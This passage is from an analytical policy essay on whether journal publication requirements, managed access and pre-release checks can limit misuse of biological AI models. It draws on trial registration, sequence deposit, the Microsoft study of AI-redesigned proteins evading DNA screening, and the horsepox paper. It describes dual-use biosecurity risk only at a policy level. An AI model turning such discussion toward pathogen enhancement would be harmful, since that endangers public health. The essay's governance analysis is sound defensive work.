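Medical journals have used this kind of influence before. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would consider only registered clinical trials, with a deadline of September 13, 2005 (Ganguli, *A Question of Quality*). Registration creates a public record of what researchers plan to test and how they will judge success, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. New trials had to be registered before enrolling patients, often years before an editor would see the results.

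*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of entries in the US government's registry rose by 73%, from 13,153 before the deadline to 22,714 after it. Most were interventional trials, in which researchers assign people to a treatment, and these grew at very different rates depending on who ran them.

| Who registered the trial | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 | Growth |
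| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 1.1 times |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 2.3 times |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | 17.7 times |
| All interventional trials | 11,025 | 19,355 | 1.8 times |

Registrations grew most in the group that includes universities, whose researchers depend heavily on publication. There was no comparison group, and scandals over the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had already increased public demand for openness about trials. But the scandals don't explain why registrations spiked in the weeks around the journals' deadline. US law doesn't explain it either, because it required companies to register only certain trials of new drugs. Trials that companies weren't legally required to register made up 4% of their registrations in May but 45% of those they added by October.

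This is good evidence that a journal rule can change what researchers disclose, but weaker evidence that it can change the research itself. Many of the new entries probably described trials that were already running, and filling in a form for an existing trial is much easier than redesigning it.

Some of the entries also contained very little. In May, Merck had given no specific drug name or serial number in 120 of its 132 entries. The editors responded to entries like these in their 2005 update, announcing that individual editors would check the data and treat blank or uninformative fields as inadequate (ICMJE 2005). By October, only 1 of Merck's 184 entries had no specific drug name or serial number. But Merck had described the main outcome it would measure for just 9 of the 46 trials it added over the summer. Across all companies, Zarin and colleagues found the main outcome field blank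 in 24% of new entries. They concluded that registering a trial was a poor guide to whether a company had followed the policy.

### Depositing DNA sequences

In the early 1980s, the staff of GenBank, the US public database of DNA sequences, typed in sequences from published papers. By 1984 they were on average more than a year behind. They asked journal editors for help, and many journals agreed to require authors to submit their sequences to the database before publication (Cinkosky, Fickett and colleagues, *Electronic Data Publishing in GenBank*).

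The British journal *Nucleic Acids Research* asked authors to prove they had deposited their data by giving an accession number, the label a database assigns to each entry. "Most people won't do it unless they are forced to," its European editor, Richard Walker, told Weisberg in *Journal to Ask For Prior Filing Of Gene Data*. Nearly a dozen journals later refused sequence papers without a number, Anderson reported in *Genome Database Booms As Journals Take The Hard Line*. By 1992 at least 36 had a deposit rule, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the Human Genome Project.

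By 1992 GenBank was getting about 95% of its data directly from researchers, and the average delay had fallen to two weeks. The journals were only partly responsible, since GenBank's staff had also written software that made submission much easier.

The rule spread even though *Nature*, one of the most prestigious journals, refused to adopt it. Its editor, John Maddox, thought a deposit requirement was beyond a journal's jurisdiction, so some sequences published there took a year or more to reach the public databases. *Nature* has required deposit since 1996, according to *Promoting best practice in nucleotide sequence data sharing* (2020). A new rule can therefore change common practice without every journal's support, but it won't cover papers in the journals that don't adopt it. If the rule is meant to prevent misuse, a few of those papers could do most of the harm.

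Some participants in the National Academies workshop suggested the deposit rule as a model for overseeing computational biology, partly because researchers already know how it works. Compliance has never been complete, though. Noor, Zimmerman and Teeter (2006), in *Data Sharing*, searched for the sequences behind papers in six journals that required deposit. Depending on the journal, the sequences for between 3% and 15% of the studies had never been submitted. Compliance has been no better for newer kinds of data such as metagenomes, which are DNA sequences from whole communities of microbes. *Every fifth published metagenome is not available to science* found that the data for at least 20% of the papers from 2016 to 2019 were missing from repositories or inaccessible.

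### Why misuse risk is harder to check

An editorial assistant can verify an accession number or a trial registration in a minute without understanding the science, and so can any reader after publication. The registry also records the date, so authors can't claim to have registered earlier than they did. In the formula, p could be close to 1 if journals checked.

Journals don't always check that a paper gives the database accession number for its data. Noor and colleagues suggested that referees think their job is to judge the science, while journal staff often lack the training to notice that a number is missing. If journals can miss this, they will find it much harder to notice that a model could help someone design a more dangerous virus, because no database issues a number certifying that a model is safe.

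Compliance is also harder to prove for a rule about withholding than for one about sharing. Authors can show that they deposited a sequence by pointing to it, but to show that they kept a model's weights private, they would have to prove that no copy exists anywhere else. An editor can search the main model hubs, but can't tell whether the authors emailed the file to 20 colleagues. An editor also can't confirm that a group left certain viruses out of its training data without examining the data.

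Journals could avoid part of this problem by checking whether authors took a required step. Participants in the National Academies workshop discussed registering computational projects in advance, with a risk assessment even for those that seem harmless. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad suggested that researchers file a risk analysis with a funder, university or preprint server and receive academic credit for it. A journal could then ask for the filing number and check whether the analysis was filed before training began.

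The date would be easy to check, but the quality of the assessment would not. An author could write "no foreseeable misuse" and comply only nominally, as Merck's early trial registry entries did. Workshop participants also proposed a short list of questions, such as whether the work could increase virulence, with any "yes" leading to a deeper review. That would make vague answers harder, but authors would still be assessing their own work, and many wouldn't recognise a problem in it.

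Authors also have less reason to cooperate. Registration and deposit both require researchers to share more, and Walker pointed out that scientists who don't care about depositing their own data want everyone else's. A group that withholds its model weights loses users and citations, while the benefit goes to the public, so C is higher and p is lower than they were for sequence deposit. The two precedents show that journals can enforce a rule that is easy to follow and easy to check. That is encouraging for a filing requirement, but much less so for a rule that requires authors to build or release a model differently.

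### How *Science* published the Microsoft study

On October 2, 2025, *Science* published a Microsoft-led study of whether AI-redesigned proteins could get past the screening of DNA orders. The researchers worried about misuse from the start, so the case shows what a journal adds when authors are already cautious.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, took an early version of the paper to a workshop in October 2023. The US National Security Council's biosecurity lead at the time read it there and told him he probably shouldn't distribute it, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. The researchers then worked in confidence with DNA companies and others for 10 months. They delayed disclosure until the companies had widely adopted a fix, Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. They therefore made their most important decision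 about secrecy roughly two years before the paper appeared, and no journal had asked for it.

The researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to print. Some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce the work, and some wanted restraint. The disagreement among reviewers that James Diggans described to the National Academies workshop was about an earlier report on the project's pilot stage, which the proceedings date to 2024. The authors kept removing information until the most cautious reviewer was satisfied, so that reviewer in effect set the standard.

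The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz told the newspaper's reporter that he wasn't surprised, because replication by bad actors "is the exact same thing we're trying to avoid". Microsoft's own account doesn't mention a rejection, so the claim relies on this one newspaper article.

Journals ask for enough detail to let other scientists repeat the work, while anyone screening for misuse wants to stop some people from repeating it. A single public text can't do both when the dangerous details are also the ones scientists need. Including those details makes the paper risky, but without them readers have to take the results on trust.

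The authors' solution was to give different readers different amounts of information. The paper is public, but the sensitive data and code are with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Microsoft describes how the scheme works:

- A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use.
- A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
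- The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.
- Successful applicants sign an agreement, including a promise not to disclose what they receive, before they get anything.
- IBBIS can release material publicly once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the tiered-access scheme permanently. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed this approach to managing an information hazard.

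The scheme is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A committee now decides who can check the work, and it might turn down a capable critic who lacks a conventional affiliation. A scientist who finds a mistake in the restricted code might not be able to publish the evidence without breaking the agreement. Neither account gives the number of applicants or indicates whether anyone has repeated the study. Most university groups couldn't afford an endowment, so other authors could copy the scheme only if a funder or publisher paid for it.

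This case gives mixed support to the prestige argument. The authors wanted to publish in *Science* enough to set up and pay for a new system of access after the journal refused them, so the journal clearly had influence. But the journal had objected that the paper revealed too little. The caution came from the authors, and the journal's reproducibility rule pushed them to share more than they had first offered, at least with people the committee approved.

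### Whether publication rewards the right behaviour

Participants in the National Academies workshop repeatedly discussed how to encourage responsible behaviour. They agreed that publishing is one of scientists' main incentives, but according to the proceedings, they emphasised that adding requirements at the publication stage would probably not create the right incentives, which needed to come earlier.

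The trial registration rule is a partial answer to this, because journals enforced it at publication but it required researchers to act before enrolling patients. A publication requirement can therefore influence research early on if it applies to an early step. If a journal only promises to look at the risks when the manuscript arrives, authors have much less reason to do anything beforehand. Workshop participants did not entirely reject using publication this way, and some suggested publication requirements to get researchers to take part after registering a project.

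A badly designed rule could also make things worse by encouraging early release. If a journal examines only models whose weights are still private, authors can avoid the examination by releasing the weights before they submit. To prevent this, a rule would also have to cover models that are already public, even though the editor can no longer stop their weights from spreading.

A harder problem is that universities reward researchers for releasing their work openly. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who serves on promotion and tenure committees, writes that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software as well as papers. He says they now give credit for code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face, but most still wouldn't see a managed-access release as a meaningful contribution. The researchers would also have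 to maintain the access system for years. Participants in the National Academies workshop similarly complained that scientists get no reward for deciding against publication or for raising concerns about other people's work.

Turner is reporting his own experience, and other committees may differ, but his point is plausible. It implies a higher C for the researchers whom journals influence most. However, a committee also rewards the paper, so a young scientist with an article in *Science* and restricted weights would probably do better than one with open weights and an article in a minor journal. If leading journals made clear that managed access wouldn't count against a paper, authors could withhold a dangerous model without losing the credit that matters most to them. This would help little with the many models whose papers those journals would reject anyway.

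Companies that don't need to publish in journals feel less of this pressure. Drug companies did register far more trials in 2005, but they wanted doctors to read about their drugs in medical journals.

### Trying another journal

Participants in the National Academies workshop pointed out that a journal can only accept or reject a manuscript, and that a rejected manuscript can still appear in another journal. Michael Imperiale hoped that better training would discourage researchers from trying one journal after another until one accepted their paper.

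The usual example is the horsepox paper, in which David Evans's group at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox is harmless to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions before vaccination eradicated it. Critics feared that somebody could use the same methods to recreate smallpox. Evans and his co-authors, one of whom had co-founded a pharmaceutical company, said the virus could lead to a new smallpox vaccine.

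The news section of *Science* reported on the horsepox synthesis in July 2017, before any journal had published it. Several critics wrote to journals urging them not to publish it, according to MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*. Two journals rejected the manuscript, ScienceAlert reports. *PLOS ONE* then published it on January 19, 2018 (Kupferschmidt 2018, *Critics see only risks, no benefits in horsepox paper*). Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) argued that the research had crossed a red line and that its techniques were directly applicable to smallpox.

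This history only partly supports the objection. Journals reject most papers for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of novelty, so the two rejections don't prove that either journal was responding to the danger. The work had been in the news for months, so the editors of *PLOS ONE* may have known about the controversy and weighed the risks differently. By July 2017 it was already public knowledge that a university laboratory could build a virus of this family from ordered DNA, and no journal could have made that secret again.

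The case does show that a single refusal achieves little when journals have no common standard, because an author needs only one acceptance. Suppose each journal has an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous paper and decides independently. The chance that three journals in a row refuse it is 0.8^3, or about 51%, and the chance that five do is about 33%. Real decisions aren't independent, because editors hear about the same controversies and consult the same experts, so the true chance of repeated refusals may be higher.

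Diggans described a problem in which the most cautious reviewer had the most influence. Across journals, the most permissive editor decides whether a paper is published, because authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. The system can therefore be too strict with authors who accept a reviewer's demands and too lenient with those who keep submitting.

Prestige reduces the damage only if the permissive journals are less respected, because refused authors then have to settle for a less prestigious publication. But respected journals may be permissive too. One participant in the National Academies workshop criticised *Cell*, among the most prestigious journals in biology, for publishing a study of how a bat coronavirus could infect human cells. The participant thought the oversight had been insufficient.

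The medical editors avoided much of this problem by adopting one rule with one deadline for a group of leading journals, which lowered N, the value of the next best outlet. Publishers could do the same for biological AI, perhaps by agreeing to ask for the same risk assessment and to tell each other about refusals. Agreeing on which models are too dangerous to release would be harder. Authors could still post the work on their own websites, but they would give up the credit that comes with a journal paper, which would be a significant loss for many academics.

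### What evidence would show an effect

Researchers could test whether journal rules affect biological AI by following the example of the trial registry. A group of journals would need to adopt a clear requirement on a fixed date, such as a risk assessment filed before training. Researchers could then compare how many models met the requirement before and after that date. A second group of models, whose developers never submit to journals, would help because an increase in both groups would suggest another cause, such as a new law or a frightening incident.

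A large effect would be easy to see. Only about 1% of the biology-specific models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey had a documented risk assessment. If a rule raised the share to 5%, about 25 of 500 new models would have an assessment, compared with about 5 at the current rate.

More paperwork wouldn't prove that anyone had built a safer model, though. Better evidence would come from what the developers did:

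- Model hubs record when somebody uploads a file. If authors began to wait for a journal's decision before releasing weights, the gap between upload and acceptance would change, and nobody would have to rely on the authors' word.
- Dated project plans could show whether groups dropped risky training data or chose managed access after a journal announced its rule.
- Interviews could establish why they did so. A developer who would have left out the data anyway tells us nothing about journals.

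There appears to be no published study of this kind. The views for and against publication requirements at the National Academies workshop were informed opinions, not based on measurements.

Individual cases don't show that journals influence how models are designed. EvolutionaryScale left viral sequences out of ESM3 under its own Responsible Development Framework, and later published a paper on the model. The timing fits the early effect that the prestige argument predicts, but nothing in Nick Sofroniew's account suggests that a journal influenced the choice. Microsoft researchers changed how they released their material to satisfy *Science*, but they were studying how well DNA screening works, and the journal had no effect on the design of any model.

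AlphaFold 3 is the clearest case of scientists using a journal's rules to pressure the developer of a biological AI model. Their protest about the missing code worked, but they were asking Google DeepMind to release more.

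## Whether restricting a paper slows the spread of a capability

A restriction that eventually fails can still do some good by delaying access. In the few months before HelixFold3 appeared, anyone who couldn't rebuild AlphaFold 3 had to use DeepMind's limited website. The diffusion argument for publication-stage review relies on delays like this one. According to this argument, if a paper is restricted, fewer people will have a dangerous capability at a given date, or they will wait longer for it, than if the paper is published as usual.

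The factor *h* can't represent this, because it covers only whether a restriction holds or fails. A restriction that lasts eight months and one that lasts a day both count as failures.

A delay is worthwhile only if something useful happens in the meantime. One participant in the National Academies workshop suggested that slowing progress towards bad outcomes could give research on countermeasures a head start. The delay in publishing the Microsoft-led study of DNA screening, for example, gave DNA companies time to adopt a fix.

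### Four ways a paper spreads a capability

A paper can draw attention to a possibility, prove that something works, explain how to do it, and point to usable files. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2011), draws similar distinctions. According to the summary in *types of information hazards*, an attention hazard comes from pointing people towards a potent idea, even one that is already known. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, and a data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

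Editors' options affect these routes very differently:

| What the paper does | Refusal | Redaction | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draws attention | Prevents it, unless the work appears elsewhere or reaches the news | Has little effect, and a visible gap may add to the interest | Postpones it |
| Proves that something works | Prevents it, on the same condition | Has no effect if the paper still states the result | Postpones it |
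| Explains how | Prevents it, on the same condition | Removes whatever the editor cuts | Postpones it |
| Points to usable files | Removes the link but not the files | Removes the link but not the files | Postpones access only if the authors also hold back the files |

Sometimes the dangerous information in a paper is that an approach works. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a genetically modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Critics worried that a similar change could help smallpox escape its vaccine, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Cutting the methods would have made the experiment harder to copy, but readers would still have learned that the approach worked.

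For most biological AI models, the model files matter more than proof that the idea works. Everyone in the field knows that protein design models exist, so proving the idea again in another paper reveals little.

A paper can also reveal the first two things while withholding the rest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can help people with limited bioscience training match or exceed experts on computer-based biology tasks. The paper acknowledges that announcing this is an attention hazard. It gives overall results without operational details, and argues that concealing the finding would hinder efforts to govern the technology.

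### Counting group-months

A paper most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover its contents themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this range the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. The zone depends on what the paper includes. A new scientific insight mainly helps very capable groups who were close to finding it themselves, code helps less capable ones, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

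Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1,000 groups could run a packaged biological model and 50 of them could rebuild it from the paper. An editor persuades the developer to withhold the package, and somebody releases a public rebuild after 8 months. The restriction has denied the model to 950 groups for 8 months each:

950 × 8 = 7,600 group-months

If the public rebuild takes only 2 months, the total falls to 1,900 group-months. The other 50 groups also lose time, but if each needs 3 months for its own rebuild, that adds only 150 group-months to the total in the 8-month case.

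The number of groups that can rebuild a model is easy to underestimate. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version's weights for 264 days, fearing that people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model before OpenAI released those weights. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same.

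The date of a public rebuild also depends on what other researchers decide. If an editor also asks the group behind the rebuild to withhold its weights, the 8 months could become much longer. Authors often argue that withholding their work is pointless because another group will soon publish it, and without a common rule, every group can make this argument. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should set this argument aside and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow.

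The same calculation applies to the people who would use the model for medicine or defence. Suppose 940 of the 950 groups are these defenders and 10 would misuse the model. If it is withheld for 8 months, the defenders lose 7,520 group-months of access and the would-be attackers lose 80. The restriction is worthwhile only if a month of access for an attacker does more than 94 times as much harm as a month for a defender does good. That is possible when the harm is a pandemic, but many attackers would fail even with the model, so the average harm could be far lower than the worst case.

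If all 10 attackers are instead among the 50 groups that can rebuild the model, the result is much worse. The other 950 groups, all defenders, lose 7,600 group-months, while the attackers lose only the time they spend rebuilding the model.

Managed access reduces the loss to defenders. Suppose the developer approves 800 of the 940 defenders after a month and the other 140 wait for the public rebuild. The defenders then lose 800 + 1,120, or 1,920 group-months. If the checks work, the 10 attackers still lose 80 group-months. Restriction is then worthwhile if delaying an attacker by a month matters only 24 times as much as delaying a defender by a month.

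How much a defender gains from a month of access varies by field. A software company can often write a patch within weeks of learning about a flaw and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with viruses that are very difficult to vaccinate against, such as HIV, where publication helps defenders less because they may have no good defence to build. A model that predicts immune escape falls between these cases, since vaccine designers can use it directly but still need time to make and test a vaccine.

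### A model of who gets delayed

The group-months example assumes that everyone outside the 50 gets the model on the same day. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which different groups find substitutes at different speeds. In it, a developer that has already trained a dual-use AI model chooses between four policies: keeping control of access, giving selected defenders a head start before public release, releasing the weights with safeguards, or releasing them with minimal restrictions.

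The choice to release or withhold a model affects three groups. If the developer withholds it, sophisticated adversaries, such as states, might build or steal a substitute or use a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some of them can find substitutes too.

Under restriction, Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a constant average rate λ_S per year, and defenders at a rate λ_D. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate. The value of access over time, counting later years for less at a discount rate ρ, is then

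A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This value rises with λ, so withholding the model gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Commey starts with λ_S at 0.95, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and λ_D at 0.70, an average wait of about 1.43 years. With ρ at 0.35, the adversaries' advantage is equivalent to about 2.2 extra months of access.

Release also helps people who had no other route, so this doesn't mean that release is better. If the capability is equally useful to each group, the amount that release adds to a group after t years is proportional to e^(−λt), the chance that the group wouldn't have found a substitute by then. At the starting values, that chance after one year is 39% for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders and close to 100% for opportunistic adversaries. In biology, the last group would include somebody with laboratory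 skills who could run a packaged tool but couldn't build one.

To find when withholding is worthwhile overall, Commey adds up the benefits of access, the harm from each kind of adversary, and a one-off cost for releasing something that nobody can recall. In the simplest version, controlled access is better than release if sophisticated adversaries find substitutes more slowly than a threshold rate:

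λ_S* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is the net loss from release if those adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do with permanent access. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so withholding is better only if adversaries need more than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, perhaps because opportunistic misuse would be severe, withholding is better if they need more than about 8.6 months. Withholding is better however quickly they find a substitute if θ is 1 or more, and release is always better if θ is 0 or less.

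The same approach can test the value of a head start for defenders, which helps only if they deploy a protection before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. With λ_S at 0.95 and a one-year head start, defenders who need about five months on average succeed about 70% of the time. If they need two years, as they might for a vaccine, the success rate falls to about 26%. Microsoft and the DNA companies were closer to the five-month case because their fix was a software update.

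The formulas follow from the assumptions, but the numbers in them are illustrative, as Commey says. At the starting values, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years followed by release with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, and controlled access was best in 18.3% of them. That share fell to 7.7% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones, so it mainly reflects which values the analyst considered plausible.

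The direction of the effects is more informative. Controlled access was best more often when opportunistic misuse was high, in 38.2% of cases in the highest quarter of its range compared with 2.5% in the lowest. An editor using this model would therefore need to know how many people a public release would newly enable. Nobody has measured that for biological tools, or how quickly adversaries or defenders find substitutes.

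Commey's real-world evidence comes mostly from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in 2025. It measures the time until a comparable open-weight model becomes available, and a particular group may not be able to use that model until much later.

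Commey assumes that each group searches for a substitute independently, which fits biological models badly. When a company posts a rebuilt protein model, adversaries and defenders can download it on the same day. If public rebuilds are the main route to a substitute, the date of the rebuild matters more than the gap between λ_S and λ_D. The assumption fits better when states build or steal a model and keep it to themselves.

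### When AI makes obscure findings easy to find

Some papers have done little harm because few people could find or understand them. Lewis and colleagues list several forms of this "security by obscurity", such as not mentioning how somebody could misuse a result or writing in jargon that only specialists understand. They add that papers rarely record the practical know-how behind an experiment. They warned in 2018 that such protection might not last as science became more accessible.

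Language models make restricting a paper even less effective, because they can search thousands of papers, explain the jargon and combine findings from different fields. Some participants in the National Academies workshop saw a key risk in AI systems making scattered, obscure information easy to find and combine. Sharma and colleagues describe a sequence in which a preprint contains sensitive detail, a language model adapts it for someone with little expertise, and that person uses commercial DNA synthesis or an automated laboratory to act on it. They screened bioRxiv only for the first step. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* provides some evidence for the second, but success on a computer task doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work.

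Withholding a finding that is hard to replace can prevent more misuse when AI makes everything else easy to find. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous procedure needs five published findings, and a reader working alone has an independent 50% chance of locating each one. The chance of finding all five is about 3%. If a language model raises each chance to 90%, the chance of finding all five rises to 59%. If an editor then withholds one finding, leaving only a 20% chance of getting it some other way, the chance of finding all five falls from 59% to 13% for the reader with the language model, and from 3% to about 1% for the reader without one. Withholding a finding would achieve almost nothing if a language model could find it in ten other papers.

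### Today's papers as tomorrow's training data

Developers train language models on text that can include scientific papers, and biological models on sequences and measurements that researchers publish. If a manuscript describes a model trained on new virology data, an editor who restricts the data may be too late to affect that model but can keep the data out of the training sets for later ones.

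Once dangerous material is public, a developer can try to remove it from a model's training data, but that takes a lot of sorting because modern training sets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats using fixed rules and software classifiers, one of which they trained on examples labelled by experts. An editor has to judge only one manuscript at a time, and even developers who don't filter anything can't train on details that never become public.

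Some evidence suggests that gaps in training data matter more for larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). To test whether such findings extend to biology, the 2026 paper compared versions of ESM-2 of different sizes, trained with different amounts of data removed, and measured how much computing power it took to restore the lost ability. If the pattern does extend to biology, withholding dangerous data would become more valuable as models grow.

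A single paper is usually a tiny part of a training set. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove to block risky predictions without also losing related beneficial ones. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data. An editor who withholds one more viral genome will therefore probably make no difference to a model trained on thousands of similar ones. Restricting rare functional data could matter more.

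The restriction also has to come before the material is public. A delay of a few months helps only with models whose developers collect their data during those months. A language model that can search the web can use a paper it wasn't trained on, so the paper can still contribute to misuse as soon as it appears.

### Objections to slowing things down

Restricting a paper can draw attention to it. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over whether to release something reveals to bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous. There is historical evidence that expressions of concern can have this effect. Japan began its biological weapons programme partly because the Geneva Protocol's ban suggested that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

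Neither example involves a journal, though. The closest evidence is that people emailed Fabio Urbina's team to ask for the toxic molecules it had withheld, but there is no sign that any of them meant harm. Fouchier had presented his bird flu results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the public argument over redaction began. The argument spread the news further, but nobody has shown that it led an attacker to the work. An editor can reduce the risk of drawing attention to a paper by refusing it quietly, as long as the authors don't publicise the refusal.

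Another objection is that a restriction would hardly slow states with weapons programmes. The reasoning is strong, since a state can hire experts, run its own experiments or steal files, but the evidence is indirect. HelixFold3 came from a large company with ordinary commercial aims, and weapons programmes don't publish how long their work takes. Shevlane and Dafoe argue, however, that we should consider everyone who might misuse a technology, not only the most capable. One participant in the National Academies workshop suggested that non-state groups generally have fewer resources and may be easier to deter. A restriction that does nothing to slow a state can still delay these groups, although it is harder to justify if states are the main threat.

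The best-documented objection is that delay holds back medicine and defence. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H, and wrote that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise it. They asked to publish without depositing its genetic sequence, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence also severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment.

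Other laboratories eventually received the bacteria that make the toxin, and their tests, published in the same journal in 2016, contradicted the claims. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The restriction had made it harder for others to discover that the danger was overstated. There is no estimate of how much time wider access would have saved, but this is much more direct evidence of harm from restriction than there is for either of the other objections.

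Open publication can also have defensive benefits that are hard to predict. Some experts thought the mousepox paper helped by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox, which prompted work on drugs. Researchers doing that work needed to know the result, but most of them probably didn't need a ready-made tool for repeating it. When a paper describes an AI model, an editor can sometimes separate the two by publishing the finding and arranging managed access to the weights.

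## Checks before and after publication

Somebody has to run managed access, and an editor who recommends it would ideally have an assessment of the model made before the paper arrived. Funders, universities and developers are better placed than journals to run the access and provide the assessment. The university group from the earlier example, which trained a protein model partly on viral sequences, could face other checks at several points between its grant application and the first laboratory test of one of its designs.

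### Before training

The group's funder could look for problems before anyone else. The Bio Funders Compact, launched in 2024 and led by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, encourages governments, foundations and venture capitalists to review biosafety and biosecurity before they award money. At this stage reviewers have only a research plan, but everything in it can still change, including the training data and how the model weights will be released. A funder can also decline to pay for the project.

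The founding signatories were the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, according to the National Academies proceedings. All three already had an interest in epidemics or biosecurity, so they probably needed less persuading than most funders. Jaime Yassif told the workshop that reviews before funding can catch risks before research occurs, especially outside the United States. But these reviews don't cover projects that are self-funded or whose funder hasn't joined.

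The group's university might have a biosafety committee, but these committees mostly oversee physical experiments. US institutions with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must have one for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. A draft NIH policy, open for comment until October 19 (*Request for Comment*, 2026), would extend the rules to all biohazards, but still only for research "in laboratory settings" (NIH summary of changes, 2026). Neither the current rules nor the draft seems to require a committee to review the training of a model on a computer.

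An institution can choose to go further. Jim Brase said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is extending its dual-use reviews to computational research, but lacks the tools and policies to make consistent, defensible decisions about releasing data and models. Livermore works on biodefence, so an ordinary computer science department would probably find this much harder.

The third possible check before training is on the data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. As *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* explains, a dataset's level depends on how much it could help somebody build an AI model with worrying capabilities. Each level adds controls to those of the levels below. The controls would focus on new functional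 data about viruses.

The proposal has precedents in medicine. The NIH's All of Us programme and OpenSAFELY in Britain already give approved researchers controlled access to sensitive health data, which means many scientists know how such a system works.

Data controls can affect developers who avoid every other check, because a company that ignores funders and journals still needs training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by several of the same researchers, suggests that data controls may be among the most effective ways to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, since computing power and coding skills are widely available.

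The levels would do little about the university group if its viral sequences came from a public database, and they wouldn't stop a laboratory from training a model on its own measurements. An approved user could also train a model on restricted data and then post the weights, which would give everyone much of the capability the model gained from the data. An access agreement would therefore have to cover models trained on the data as well as the data.

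### Before release

An evaluator can test a model after training, while the developer still controls every copy. In *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed making such tests compulsory for a narrow class of models. A US federal agency could require developers, including private companies, to submit these models for independent evaluation before release and to add safeguards if necessary.

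A model would qualify if it used a very large amount of computing power, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological sequences or structures. It would also qualify if it used less computing power on especially sensitive data that isn't widely accessible, such as new data linking viral genes to the capacity for pandemic spread.

The computing threshold would currently cover very few models. EvolutionaryScale reported using about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train its largest ESM3 model, which is less than one-ninetieth of the threshold. Identifying models would therefore depend almost entirely on the second criterion, which requires officials to find out what data a developer has used. The university group's model would probably meet neither criterion.

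Bloomfield and colleagues wanted evaluators to test whether a qualifying model could plausibly help make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity and medicines. Officials would set the thresholds in advance and start with a presumption in favour of openness. Where a direct test would be dangerous, evaluators could use a substitute, such as checking whether AI-controlled robots can synthesise a harmless pathogen without help.

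An evaluation can also go out of date as soon as somebody modifies the model. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data and published the weights. Within weeks, other scientists fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a harmless family, but an evaluator who had tested only the original Evo would have missed what the fine-tuned version could do. Before an open release, evaluators should therefore also fine-tune the model themselves and test that version.

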